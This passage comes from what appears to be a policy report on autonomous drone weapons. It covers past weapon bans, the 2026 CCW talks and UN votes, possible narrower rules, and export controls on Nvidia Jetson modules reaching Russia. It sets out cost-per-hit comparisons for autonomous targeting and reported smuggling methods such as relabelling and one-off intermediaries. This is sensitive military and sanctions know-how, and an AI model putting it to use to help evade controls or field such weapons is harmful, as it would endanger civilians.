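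Germany began unrestricted submarine attacks in 1915 but cut back under American pressure after it sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing almost 1,200 people, and later damaged the ferry *Sussex*. For a time, the risk of war with the United States outweighed the gain. Then German admirals calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917, knowing that the United States would probably enter the war. The United States entered in April, and Britain did not make peace.

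States restored the rule in a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted, but it broke down again soon after war began in 1939. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 largely over such attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on it, partly because Britain and the United States had done much the same.

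The sinkings made breaches obvious to everyone, but neither publicity nor punishment was enough to stop them. Obeying the rule would have made submarines far less effective, and no other weapon could do the same damage to an enemy's shipping. Each side could also point to the other's conduct. Merchant ships carried guns and radioed submarines' positions, which made it easier to argue that they were no longer civilian.

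A rule that requires a human to choose every target could face the same problem under heavy jamming, because drones are vulnerable through their radio link, much as submarines were vulnerable when they surfaced. But drone crews can use fibre-optic cable instead of radio, whereas submariners had no such alternative to surfacing.

### When bans hold

| Case | Usefulness | Substitutes | Could others see a breach? | Threat to the state | Result |
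|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Many | Probably, from injuries | Low | Held |
| Landmines, most members | Moderate | Some | Yes | Mostly low | Held |
| Landmines, five states near Russia | High | Some | Yes | High | States left in 2025–26 |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very high | Few | Yes | Extreme | Collapsed |

States maintained restraint when a weapon offered them little, but abandoned it when they felt threatened and had no equally good substitute. This supports the moderate thesis. It also suggests that those who want to preserve human control should reduce the military disadvantages of keeping it, for instance by improving cables and jam-resistant radios.

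Others could probably have seen a breach in every case, so visibility doesn't explain the different results. It could still be necessary, as it is in Dasdan's repeated contests. Autonomous targeting would be much harder to police. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements. Under one treaty, they measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector examining a drone might find a camera and a computer but couldn't easily tell whether its crew had let the software choose targets the week before.

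These cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only four rows, and two of them cover the same treaty. Usefulness and threat also increase together down the table, so either could matter more.

Hindsight also makes the pattern look neater. People tend to call a weapon useless after they have given it up, and a ban that fails early may leave little trace. LOCAAS is a valuable case partly because CSBA judged the weapon useful before its fate was settled. Older autonomous weapons may be a poor guide to newer ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent change is the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than the earlier, more limited systems were used in. Classifications also change over time. In 2020 the table would have listed Finland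 among the states where the landmine ban had held.

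## What happened to the rules as autonomy became cheap

The binding rules on autonomous weapons have not changed as guidance modules became cheap. No treaty dealt specifically with these weapons in 2023, when hardly any cheap drones carried a module, and none does now that a module costs less than $100. Governments broadly accept that existing international law applies to these weapons, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms, but they disagree about whether it is enough. More of them now say they want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have kept weakening the texts that could lead to one.

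### Slow talks about a rare weapon

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up the formal expert group that still meets. Cheap drones could not find a tank by themselves at the time, so governments had a chance to agree on limits before their armies came to depend on autonomous weapons.

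They made little use of it. The group adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019, and in December 2021 an American official rejected a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. In 2023 members told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This was a cautious task, because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, and "elements" are only parts of one.

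By September 2025 the group's draft was far enough along for 42 states to say they were ready to negotiate from it, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty.

### More supporters and a weaker report

WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them.

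Before the March session, some participants complained that the draft no longer included language they had agreed on about predictability, traceability and reliability, as Reaching Critical Will reported. When the group adopted its final report in September, the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called the agreement of 128 states positive news, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Unanimous approval does not show that the text is strong, because a report that needs the approval of 128 governments has to satisfy the most reluctant of them.

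### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil had called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. In a video message to delegates, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

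Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Later bargaining took place in private, and the most detailed account of it is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which funds work towards a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he reports the successive wordings in enough detail to show what negotiators conceded with each change.

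| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
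| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, so treaty supporters gave up their main demand when they accepted "instrument" instead to win Russian and American support. Russia reportedly then objected to "negotiate", which implies bargaining over commitments, and to "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have specified the kind of rules to be drafted. Both phrases were removed within an hour and a half. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

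The United States blocked less in those last hours, but it had helped weaken the text earlier in the week. According to Jurist, a legal news service, American delegates preferred voluntary norms, while the Russians argued that existing law already governs the technology. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by CNA, also attributes the watered-down result to opposition from both countries.

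Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They would make up 77 percent of the CCW's members if all 98 belonged to it, but some may not. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's figure of more than 100.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the expert group must now draft a whole instrument instead of a set of elements, but it falls clearly short of what most states wanted.

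### What remains open until 2028

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write its text. States will decide only at the end whether to adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, so a government can help draft strict rules for two years and then refuse to be bound by them. The mandate doesn't require the text to prohibit anything. Any member can block the draft or its adoption.

Even if states agree on a CCW protocol, it will enter into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it will bind only the states that accept it. Rules agreed at the end of 2028 could hardly apply before the middle of 2029. Russia went from testing its autonomous Molniya to using it repeatedly in about two months. After the conference, humanitarian groups warned that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes 2026, *Killer robots*). Without an agreed rule in the meantime,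 armies' habits may determine what counts as acceptable, as Bode and Huelss would expect.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a UN General Assembly resolution, so the Assembly's yearly votes on autonomous weapons show more clearly what governments are willing to support. But the resolutions are not binding and have never started treaty negotiations, so governments give up little by voting yes.

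| Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | For or did not vote |
| Autumn 2026, committee | 163 for; rest unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The country votes for 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2025 record lists only the states that voted against or abstained. Ukraine is in neither group, so it either voted in favour or did not take part.

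The last row covers the First Committee, where states vote before the full Assembly does. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is undated but appears to describe the 2026 vote. The fair comparison is with the 2025 committee vote, when 156 states voted in favour. Support may have risen slightly, but it was already so broad that these votes can't show much growth.

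The resolutions became less ambitious. The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and 96 states attended its consultations in May 2025. The next resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", but it also urged CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States and Russia voted against this a year before they resisted the same step in Geneva.

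### Did the weapon become too useful to ban?

If the strong cost thesis is right, we would expect governments to have tolerated talk of a treaty while autonomous weapons were hypothetical, and to have begun blocking one once the weapons could win battles. Opposition should have hardened around 2025, when autonomy boomed in Ukraine, and hardened most in the states with the most to gain.

The American votes fit those dates, since the United States switched from yes to no in 2025. But it also had a new administration that year, and it made the same switch on a separate resolution about AI in the military. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation complained that the AI resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. That is an objection to UN regulation itself, and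 it would apply whatever a guidance module cost. The United States had also rejected a binding treaty in 2021. Its policy changed less than the votes suggest, from accepting talks but not a treaty to resisting even a mandate for treaty talks.

Russia's position barely changed. In November 2023, when few cheap drones had even terminal guidance, its delegate announced a vote against the first such resolution, according to a UN General Assembly transcript. A later fall in price can't explain that objection. Russia may still have objected because it expected the weapon to be useful, and in a 2024 working paper it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That would explain why Russia objects, but not why the talks failed in 2026 rather than in 2016.

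Ukraine is the hardest case for this explanation. Few countries have more to gain from autonomous targeting, and Ukraine was testing drones capable of it, yet it stopped abstaining in 2025. So did Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, even as they were leaving the landmine treaty. Poland, which was also leaving the treaty, kept abstaining. The four governments that stopped abstaining may have been willing to support a resolution that required nothing of them, or may have wanted to stand with European allies who had already voted for it. Either way, the threat from Russia didn't lead them to oppose rules on autonomous weapons, though it did push them out of the landmine ban.

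### Did visible danger win support for rules?

The opposite explanation is that governments demand rules once they see what the weapon does. Campaigners' counts seem to support this, rising from 42 states in September 2025 to over 70 in March 2026 and 98 in November.

These counts don't all measure the same thing, since the 42 said they were ready to negotiate from a particular draft, while the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. The expert group's mandate was also about to expire, so undecided governments would have had a reason to take a position in 2026 even without any new drones.

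The largest well-dated jump in the count came in March, four months before the autonomous strike in Zaporizhzhia, so that strike can't have caused it. Stop Killer Robots still gave the count as "over 70" in August. On 25 August, Guterres and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The count was much higher by November. The publicity, the deadline or both may have contributed to that increase.

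France and Germany are better evidence that views hardened. In 2017 they proposed only a political declaration, which would have bound nobody. By October 2026 both were calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. Both make advanced weapons, so they had something to lose from a treaty, and both have followed the war in Ukraine closely, so they knew what the drones could do. Many of the other supporters have no such drones, so their support is weaker evidence of whether a norm can hold when states are tempted to break it.

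### Would the consensus rule have stopped the talks anyway?

If each of the CCW's 128 members had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a decision, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. With a 2 percent chance each, it would be under 8 percent. The real chance of agreement is higher, because governments influence one another and most will not stand alone. But a government willing to stand alone can block a decision indefinitely.

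The CCW's history also fits. According to the Guardian, it has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. For most of that time, autonomous targeting was not yet cheap. Its members adopted a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing explosives left behind after a war.

Yet states agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule, because Russia and the United States were willing to accept the ban. The rule lets a state block an agreement, but the state still needs a reason to do so. If the 98 states could have outvoted Russia and the United States in Geneva, they would have got their negotiations and perhaps a treaty, but that would not have restrained the two countries if they refused to join.

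The order of events fits best with long-standing opposition from a few powerful states and a procedure that lets them prevail. Falling prices made the outcome matter more and may have strengthened American resistance, but there is little sign that they turned supporters of a treaty into opponents.

### Narrower rules that might survive

Heavy jamming would make a total ban on autonomous targeting hard to maintain, but many governments favour a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC likewise wants to ban unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people, and to limit the others by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks.

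A ban on targeting people is easy to state and covers the cases where machines are worst at telling combatants from civilians. A drone could still attack a tank with people inside, because the ban restricts only what the software looks for. In 2018 an army might have given up little by accepting the ban. Now that Russia relies on small groups of infantry, it would rule out one of the uses Ukraine would most want. The ban will be easier to keep if pilots can attack infantry with drones controlled by cable.

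Limits on area would also prevent some mistakes. Suppose a drone is looking for a truck that scouts saw six minutes ago and that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour across open ground. The truck could be anywhere within four kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres. If there are two civilian vehicles in each square kilometre and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for military ones, a search of the whole area will pick out one civilian vehicle on average. Limiting the search to five square kilometres reduces the average to 0.1, but the truck can leave an area that size in less than two minutes. The limit would make drones only slightly less effective against a parked gun, but much less effective against moving vehicles far behind the front, and hitting those vehicles is among the best reasons to want autonomy.

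States could also ban autonomous attacks in towns. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons is a precedent, since it forbids dropping them from aircraft on military targets among concentrations of civilians. An army fighting over fields and tree lines would lose little. The ban would have covered the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but attacking civilian sites is already illegal, and an army that breaks that law would probably ignore the ban too. The ban would do more to restrain armies that try to obey the law but are tempted to trust their software too much.

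| Rule | What an army gives up | Works without a radio link? | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | A lot where infantry is the main target | Yes | Sometimes, from recovered software |
| Limits on area and duration | Most against moving targets | Yes, if the drone knows its position | Rarely |
| No autonomous attacks in towns | Little at a rural front | Yes, if the drone knows its position | Sometimes, from wreckage |
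| A person must be able to stop each attack | Most of the benefit under heavy jamming | No | Rarely |

Rules that a crew can satisfy before launch are most likely to last, because jamming doesn't make them impossible to follow. A crew can set a time limit and leave people off the list of targets even if it loses contact with the drone after launch. If a rule required crews to supervise the drone in flight, an army under heavy jamming would have to break the rule or give up the weapon.

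Outsiders would still find most breaches hard to prove. Investigators could read the target list in the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it. Governments could require commanders to record the area, time limit and target types they set for each launch. These records would help an honest army investigate its own mistakes, but no army would let an enemy inspect them during a war.

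### Negotiating somewhere else

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Canada and other governments did this in 1997, when they negotiated the landmine ban separately because they thought the CCW's rules on mines were too weak. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. States can also go through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

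Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove the veto and let the more than 60 UN members outside it take part. Supporters could restore the words dropped in Geneva without waiting until 2028. They would probably get a stricter treaty, but without some of the states that matter most. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the General Assembly, had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons.

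A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness. It would increase *N*, the weight of the norm, mainly for governments that already take the norm seriously, and would do little to restrain Russia. While the war continues, Ukraine would be unlikely to accept a limit that Russia rejects. Countries near Russia might join in peacetime and leave when they feel threatened, as five of them did with the landmine treaty.

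The case for going ahead is stronger if the treaty also covers trade. France, Germany and Italy make weapons and have called for negotiations. If they agreed not to export drones that break the rules, the treaty would affect buyers who never signed it. Such a ban would be hard to write for drones whose target selection comes as a software update, and buyers could still turn to American, Chinese or Israeli suppliers. But a buyer who wants European weapons for other reasons might accept the limits to get them.

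## Whether controls on chips can keep the cost high

Governments that can't agree on a treaty could try to keep autonomous targeting expensive instead. If cost is the barrier, they could do this without Russia's consent, provided they can keep cheap onboard computers out of its drone factories. The United States and its allies have been trying to do so since 2022, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

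### Rules written for bigger computers

Nvidia's Jetson computers, which investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones, are ordinary commercial products for robots and cameras. NVIDIA (2026) reports that more than 3 million developers have built on its robotics products. One customer is Wing, owned by Google's parent company, whose drones deliver shopping to homes.

Most American rules on AI hardware are aimed at much larger systems than those on drones. The export controls of October 2022, meant to slow China's military modernisation, apply to chips above set levels of processing power and connection speed. Gupta and Reddie trace this approach to the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. An executive order of 2023, which the Trump administration later revoked, also focused on models with at least tens of billions of parameters,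 the numbers set during training. The recognition models that Ukraine runs on Jetsons have only millions of parameters.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* explains that controls on chips don't typically stop a start-up, a laboratory or a hobbyist from buying a low-power computer such as Nvidia's Jetson. Regulators could lower the performance threshold enough to cover a Jetson, but the rules would then probably also cover many laptops and game consoles.

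Russia faces stricter rules, because sanctions also restrict sales of chips far below those thresholds. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. But a computer is easy to resell to Russia when almost anyone else can buy it off the shelf.

### How the modules reach Russia

The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies have bought more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to Faisal's *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (2026). Yle used customs records to identify more than 300 intermediaries in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Two were Finnish, and the head of one faces charges of violating sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

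Most of the intermediaries made only one delivery. Western governments have since sanctioned nearly 80 of them, but blacklisting a company after its only delivery achieves little.

In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) cites a Reuters report that $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including an older Jetson model, entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. That is about $3.5 million a month through one route, whereas Yle's total averages about $2 million a month over the whole war. The trade may have shrunk as enforcement improved, or dealers may have become better at hiding it. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* describes smugglers who relabel the hardware as consumer gadgets. Other Jetsons arrive inside foreign products, such as the Chinese mini-PC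 in the V2U, and a search for Nvidia goods could miss those.

Neither total shows how many Jetsons Russia obtained, because both cover all kinds of Nvidia products. If a tenth of the $108 million was spent on Jetsons at $400 each, it would have bought 27,000 of them. Russia was launching at most about 300 Molniyas a month around Zaporizhzhia, so even a tenth of those Jetsons would have supplied them for nine months. Controls would have had to be almost perfect to prevent a trial that small.

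Mass-producing a million drones with a $400 computer in each would take $400 million worth of computers, nearly four times the value of everything Yle traced in almost five years. Orders that large would be harder to hide, although Russia's buyers already handle large sums. Fortune (2026) reports that Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods it needed for military production in the first ten months of 2023.

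### How high the mark-up would have to be

Nobody appears to have published what Russian drone makers pay for a smuggled Jetson, but the break-even rule gives the price above which autonomy would no longer be worth buying.

In this example, a Jetson lets the $400 drone from the earlier examples choose its own targets, and the drone hits 40 percent of the time. The same drone with a pilot and no module costs $2,000 per hit, or $4,000 under heavy jamming. These figures are illustrative, except for the two list prices for Nvidia's entry-level Orin kit, and exclude any loss from wrongful attacks.

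| Price of the Jetson | Cost per hit | Cheaper than a pilot? | Cheaper than a pilot under heavy jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $249 (list price until July 2026) | $1,623 | Yes | Yes |
| $399 (list price since then) | $1,998 | Barely | Yes |
| $798 (double) | $2,995 | No | Yes |
| $1,197 (triple) | $3,993 | No | Barely |
| $1,596 (four times) | $4,990 | No | No |

Without heavy jamming, almost any mark-up on the computer's current list price would make the autonomous drone the worse buy, but with heavy jamming, controls would have to triple that price. If the army is short of pilots, they would have to raise it much further. At the earlier crew costs of $600 for a piloted launch and $60 for an autonomous one, the Jetson pays for itself at prices up to $1,540 without heavy jamming and $3,540 with it, the latter nearly nine times the list price. Controls affect only the price of the computer,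 while jamming and a shortage of pilots make piloted drones more expensive to use.

Russia could apparently afford the mark-up, since it put Jetsons into plywood drones and flew them at petrol stations. This is weak evidence, because a unit testing a new weapon may not care what each one costs. The mark-up hardly matters for expensive weapons. The S-71M cruise missile contained a Jetson model that now lists at $999, and even ten times that would be a small part of the price of most cruise missiles.

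A comparison with Ukraine is more informative. Russia has to smuggle Jetsons, yet it went further with autonomous targeting than Ukraine, which can buy them legally and uses them on a large scale. Something other than a shortage of chips therefore held Ukraine back.

### Narrow AI without a frontier industry

Russia did this while far behind in frontier AI, the largest and most capable general models. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that it succeeded by investing heavily in narrow military uses. Vladimir Putin had hoped for much more and spent billions on AI. But the seizure of Crimea cut Russian academics off from their foreign colleagues just as the field was starting to grow quickly, and the full-scale invasion drove many technology workers abroad.

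Target recognition does not require a large language model, and it needs far fewer people and far less computing than a frontier model does. The Molfar study describes a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS, and who was later named on patents for recognising military equipment. In 2023 a co-founder of Albatros, a Russian drone maker, told the defence ministry about talks with an AI team on guidance for FPV drones.

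The right training images can matter more than powerful chips, and export limits on processors don't cover images. Gupta and Reddie give the example of a Chinese dataset for training software to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Russia has plenty of its own images from the war in Ukraine.

Russia could also buy most of the hardware. Ukrainian intelligence found that the great majority of the V2U's internal parts came from China, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Being years behind in designing chips and general AI models does little to hold back a country that can combine foreign parts with modest software of its own.

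### When prices rose for everyone

In 2026 the AI boom raised the price of small computers independently of export controls. Data centres were buying up memory chips, which Jetsons also need. Laptop memory eventually cost nearly six times as much as before the shortage, according to TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs*. By April, Nvidia was phasing out older Jetsons early because their memory had become scarce, and some other small computers had quadrupled in price since 2024, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026).

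In July Nvidia raised prices across the whole Jetson range by 33 to 101 percent. It gave no reason, but Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that industry observers suspect memory costs are the cause.

The cost of computing can rise, though it hasn't returned to where it started. The entry-level Orin kit fell from $499 at its launch in 2023 to $249 in December 2024, and has since risen to $399 (JetsonHacks, 2026). Nvidia expects to release a successor with twice the performance in the first half of 2027. If that also costs $399, buyers will get more computing per dollar than they did at $249.

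The price of fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot keep control of a drone despite jamming, rose much more. CRU, a market analysis firm, attributes the growth in demand mainly to AI data centres and partly to drones.

| Item | Earlier price | Price in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level Orin kit | $249 | $399 | Notebookcheck |
| Fibre per km, Chinese average | $2.33 | $5.83 | Kyiv Post |
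| Fibre per km, for drone makers | $4–5 | $20–30 | Militarnyi |
| 50 km spool in Ukraine | $300 | About $2,500 | 404 Media |

The Chinese average comes from Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*, and the drone makers' price from Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. The last row is one soldier's account, quoted in 404 Media (2026). He added in May that troops were using fibre less than before.

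Neither army can easily avoid these prices. Ukraine assembles its own spools but imports the fibre, according to DroneXL (2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China* reports that Chinese suppliers raised their prices for Russian customers by 2.5 to 4 times. Russia has nevertheless secured 37 million miles of cable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. That would supply about three million drones with 20 kilometres each.

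These price rises probably made autonomy more attractive, even though its own hardware became more expensive. The cost of 20 kilometres of fibre rose by $520, from $80 at $4 a kilometre to $600 at $30, while the Jetson kit went up by only $150. In the earlier comparison with the Nemesis brigade's guided drones, a fibre-optic drone that hit 70 percent of the time was cheaper per hit if its cable and equipment added less than $340. At the new price, $340 buys about 11 kilometres of fibre, down from 85.

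When fibre-optic cable gets more expensive, an army can switch to terminal guidance or a satellite link, so higher prices don't lead directly to machines choosing targets. Militarnyi reports that a Starlink terminal now costs less than a coil of fibre. Russia has no comparable network of its own, so expensive fibre probably gives it a stronger reason than Ukraine to adopt autonomy.

Armies will also pay a lot for something that works. Ukraine's National Guard still relied mainly on fibre-optic cable in September 2026, months after its price had begun a several-fold rise. Armies may likewise pay a smuggler's mark-up for a useful computer.

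Governments that want people to keep choosing targets might therefore do better to make cable cheap than to make chips expensive. In June 2025, Ukraine's parliament passed tax and customs incentives for domestic cable production.

### What controls can still achieve

Controls could at least delay an army, but the delay seems short. Markings on the processor in the S-71M showed that its maker had packaged it as late as October 2025. Ukrainian intelligence announced the find in August 2026. The chip had therefore taken at most ten months to pass through the supply chain, go into a missile and reach Ukrainian intelligence.

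Traceability is a more solid benefit of controls. Sanctions turn an ordinary sale into an offence, so customs records and serial numbers become evidence. Yle's investigation depended on such records, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has mapped the routes that restricted Nvidia chips take to China.

Investigators can track Nvidia's products better than the company says it can. American law obliges Nvidia to check who will use its products, according to Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, Nvidia replies that it can't track products after it has sold them and that many resellers offer used Jetsons. In a Texas lawsuit, Ukrainians injured in Russian airstrikes are seeking damages from American chip companies for allegedly letting their components reach Russia. If they win, chip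 makers will have a financial reason to watch their distributors more closely.

The best argument for controls is that they may limit volume. A few thousand computers for a trial will get through, but it is much harder to get a million a year reliably through companies that each deliver once. Experience with larger chips is only mildly encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Jetsons are probably easier to smuggle, because they are smaller and cheaper and far more people sell them.

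Controls on Jetsons would at least affect the step that matters here, finding and classifying targets. Molfar's researchers think that this step calls for something like a Jetson, while a hobbyist's credit-card-sized computer, or a Chinese equivalent, is enough for terminal guidance. But after the July price rise, robot builders on the forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* began comparing alternatives from AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Chinese manufacturers. A Russian drone maker could switch to one of these once it had adapted its software.

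A shortage of good computers might also make autonomous drones less accurate without making them rarer, because an army that cares little about wrongful attacks can use weaker computers and accept more mistakes. If Russia did this, many of the people harmed by the mistakes would be Ukrainian civilians.
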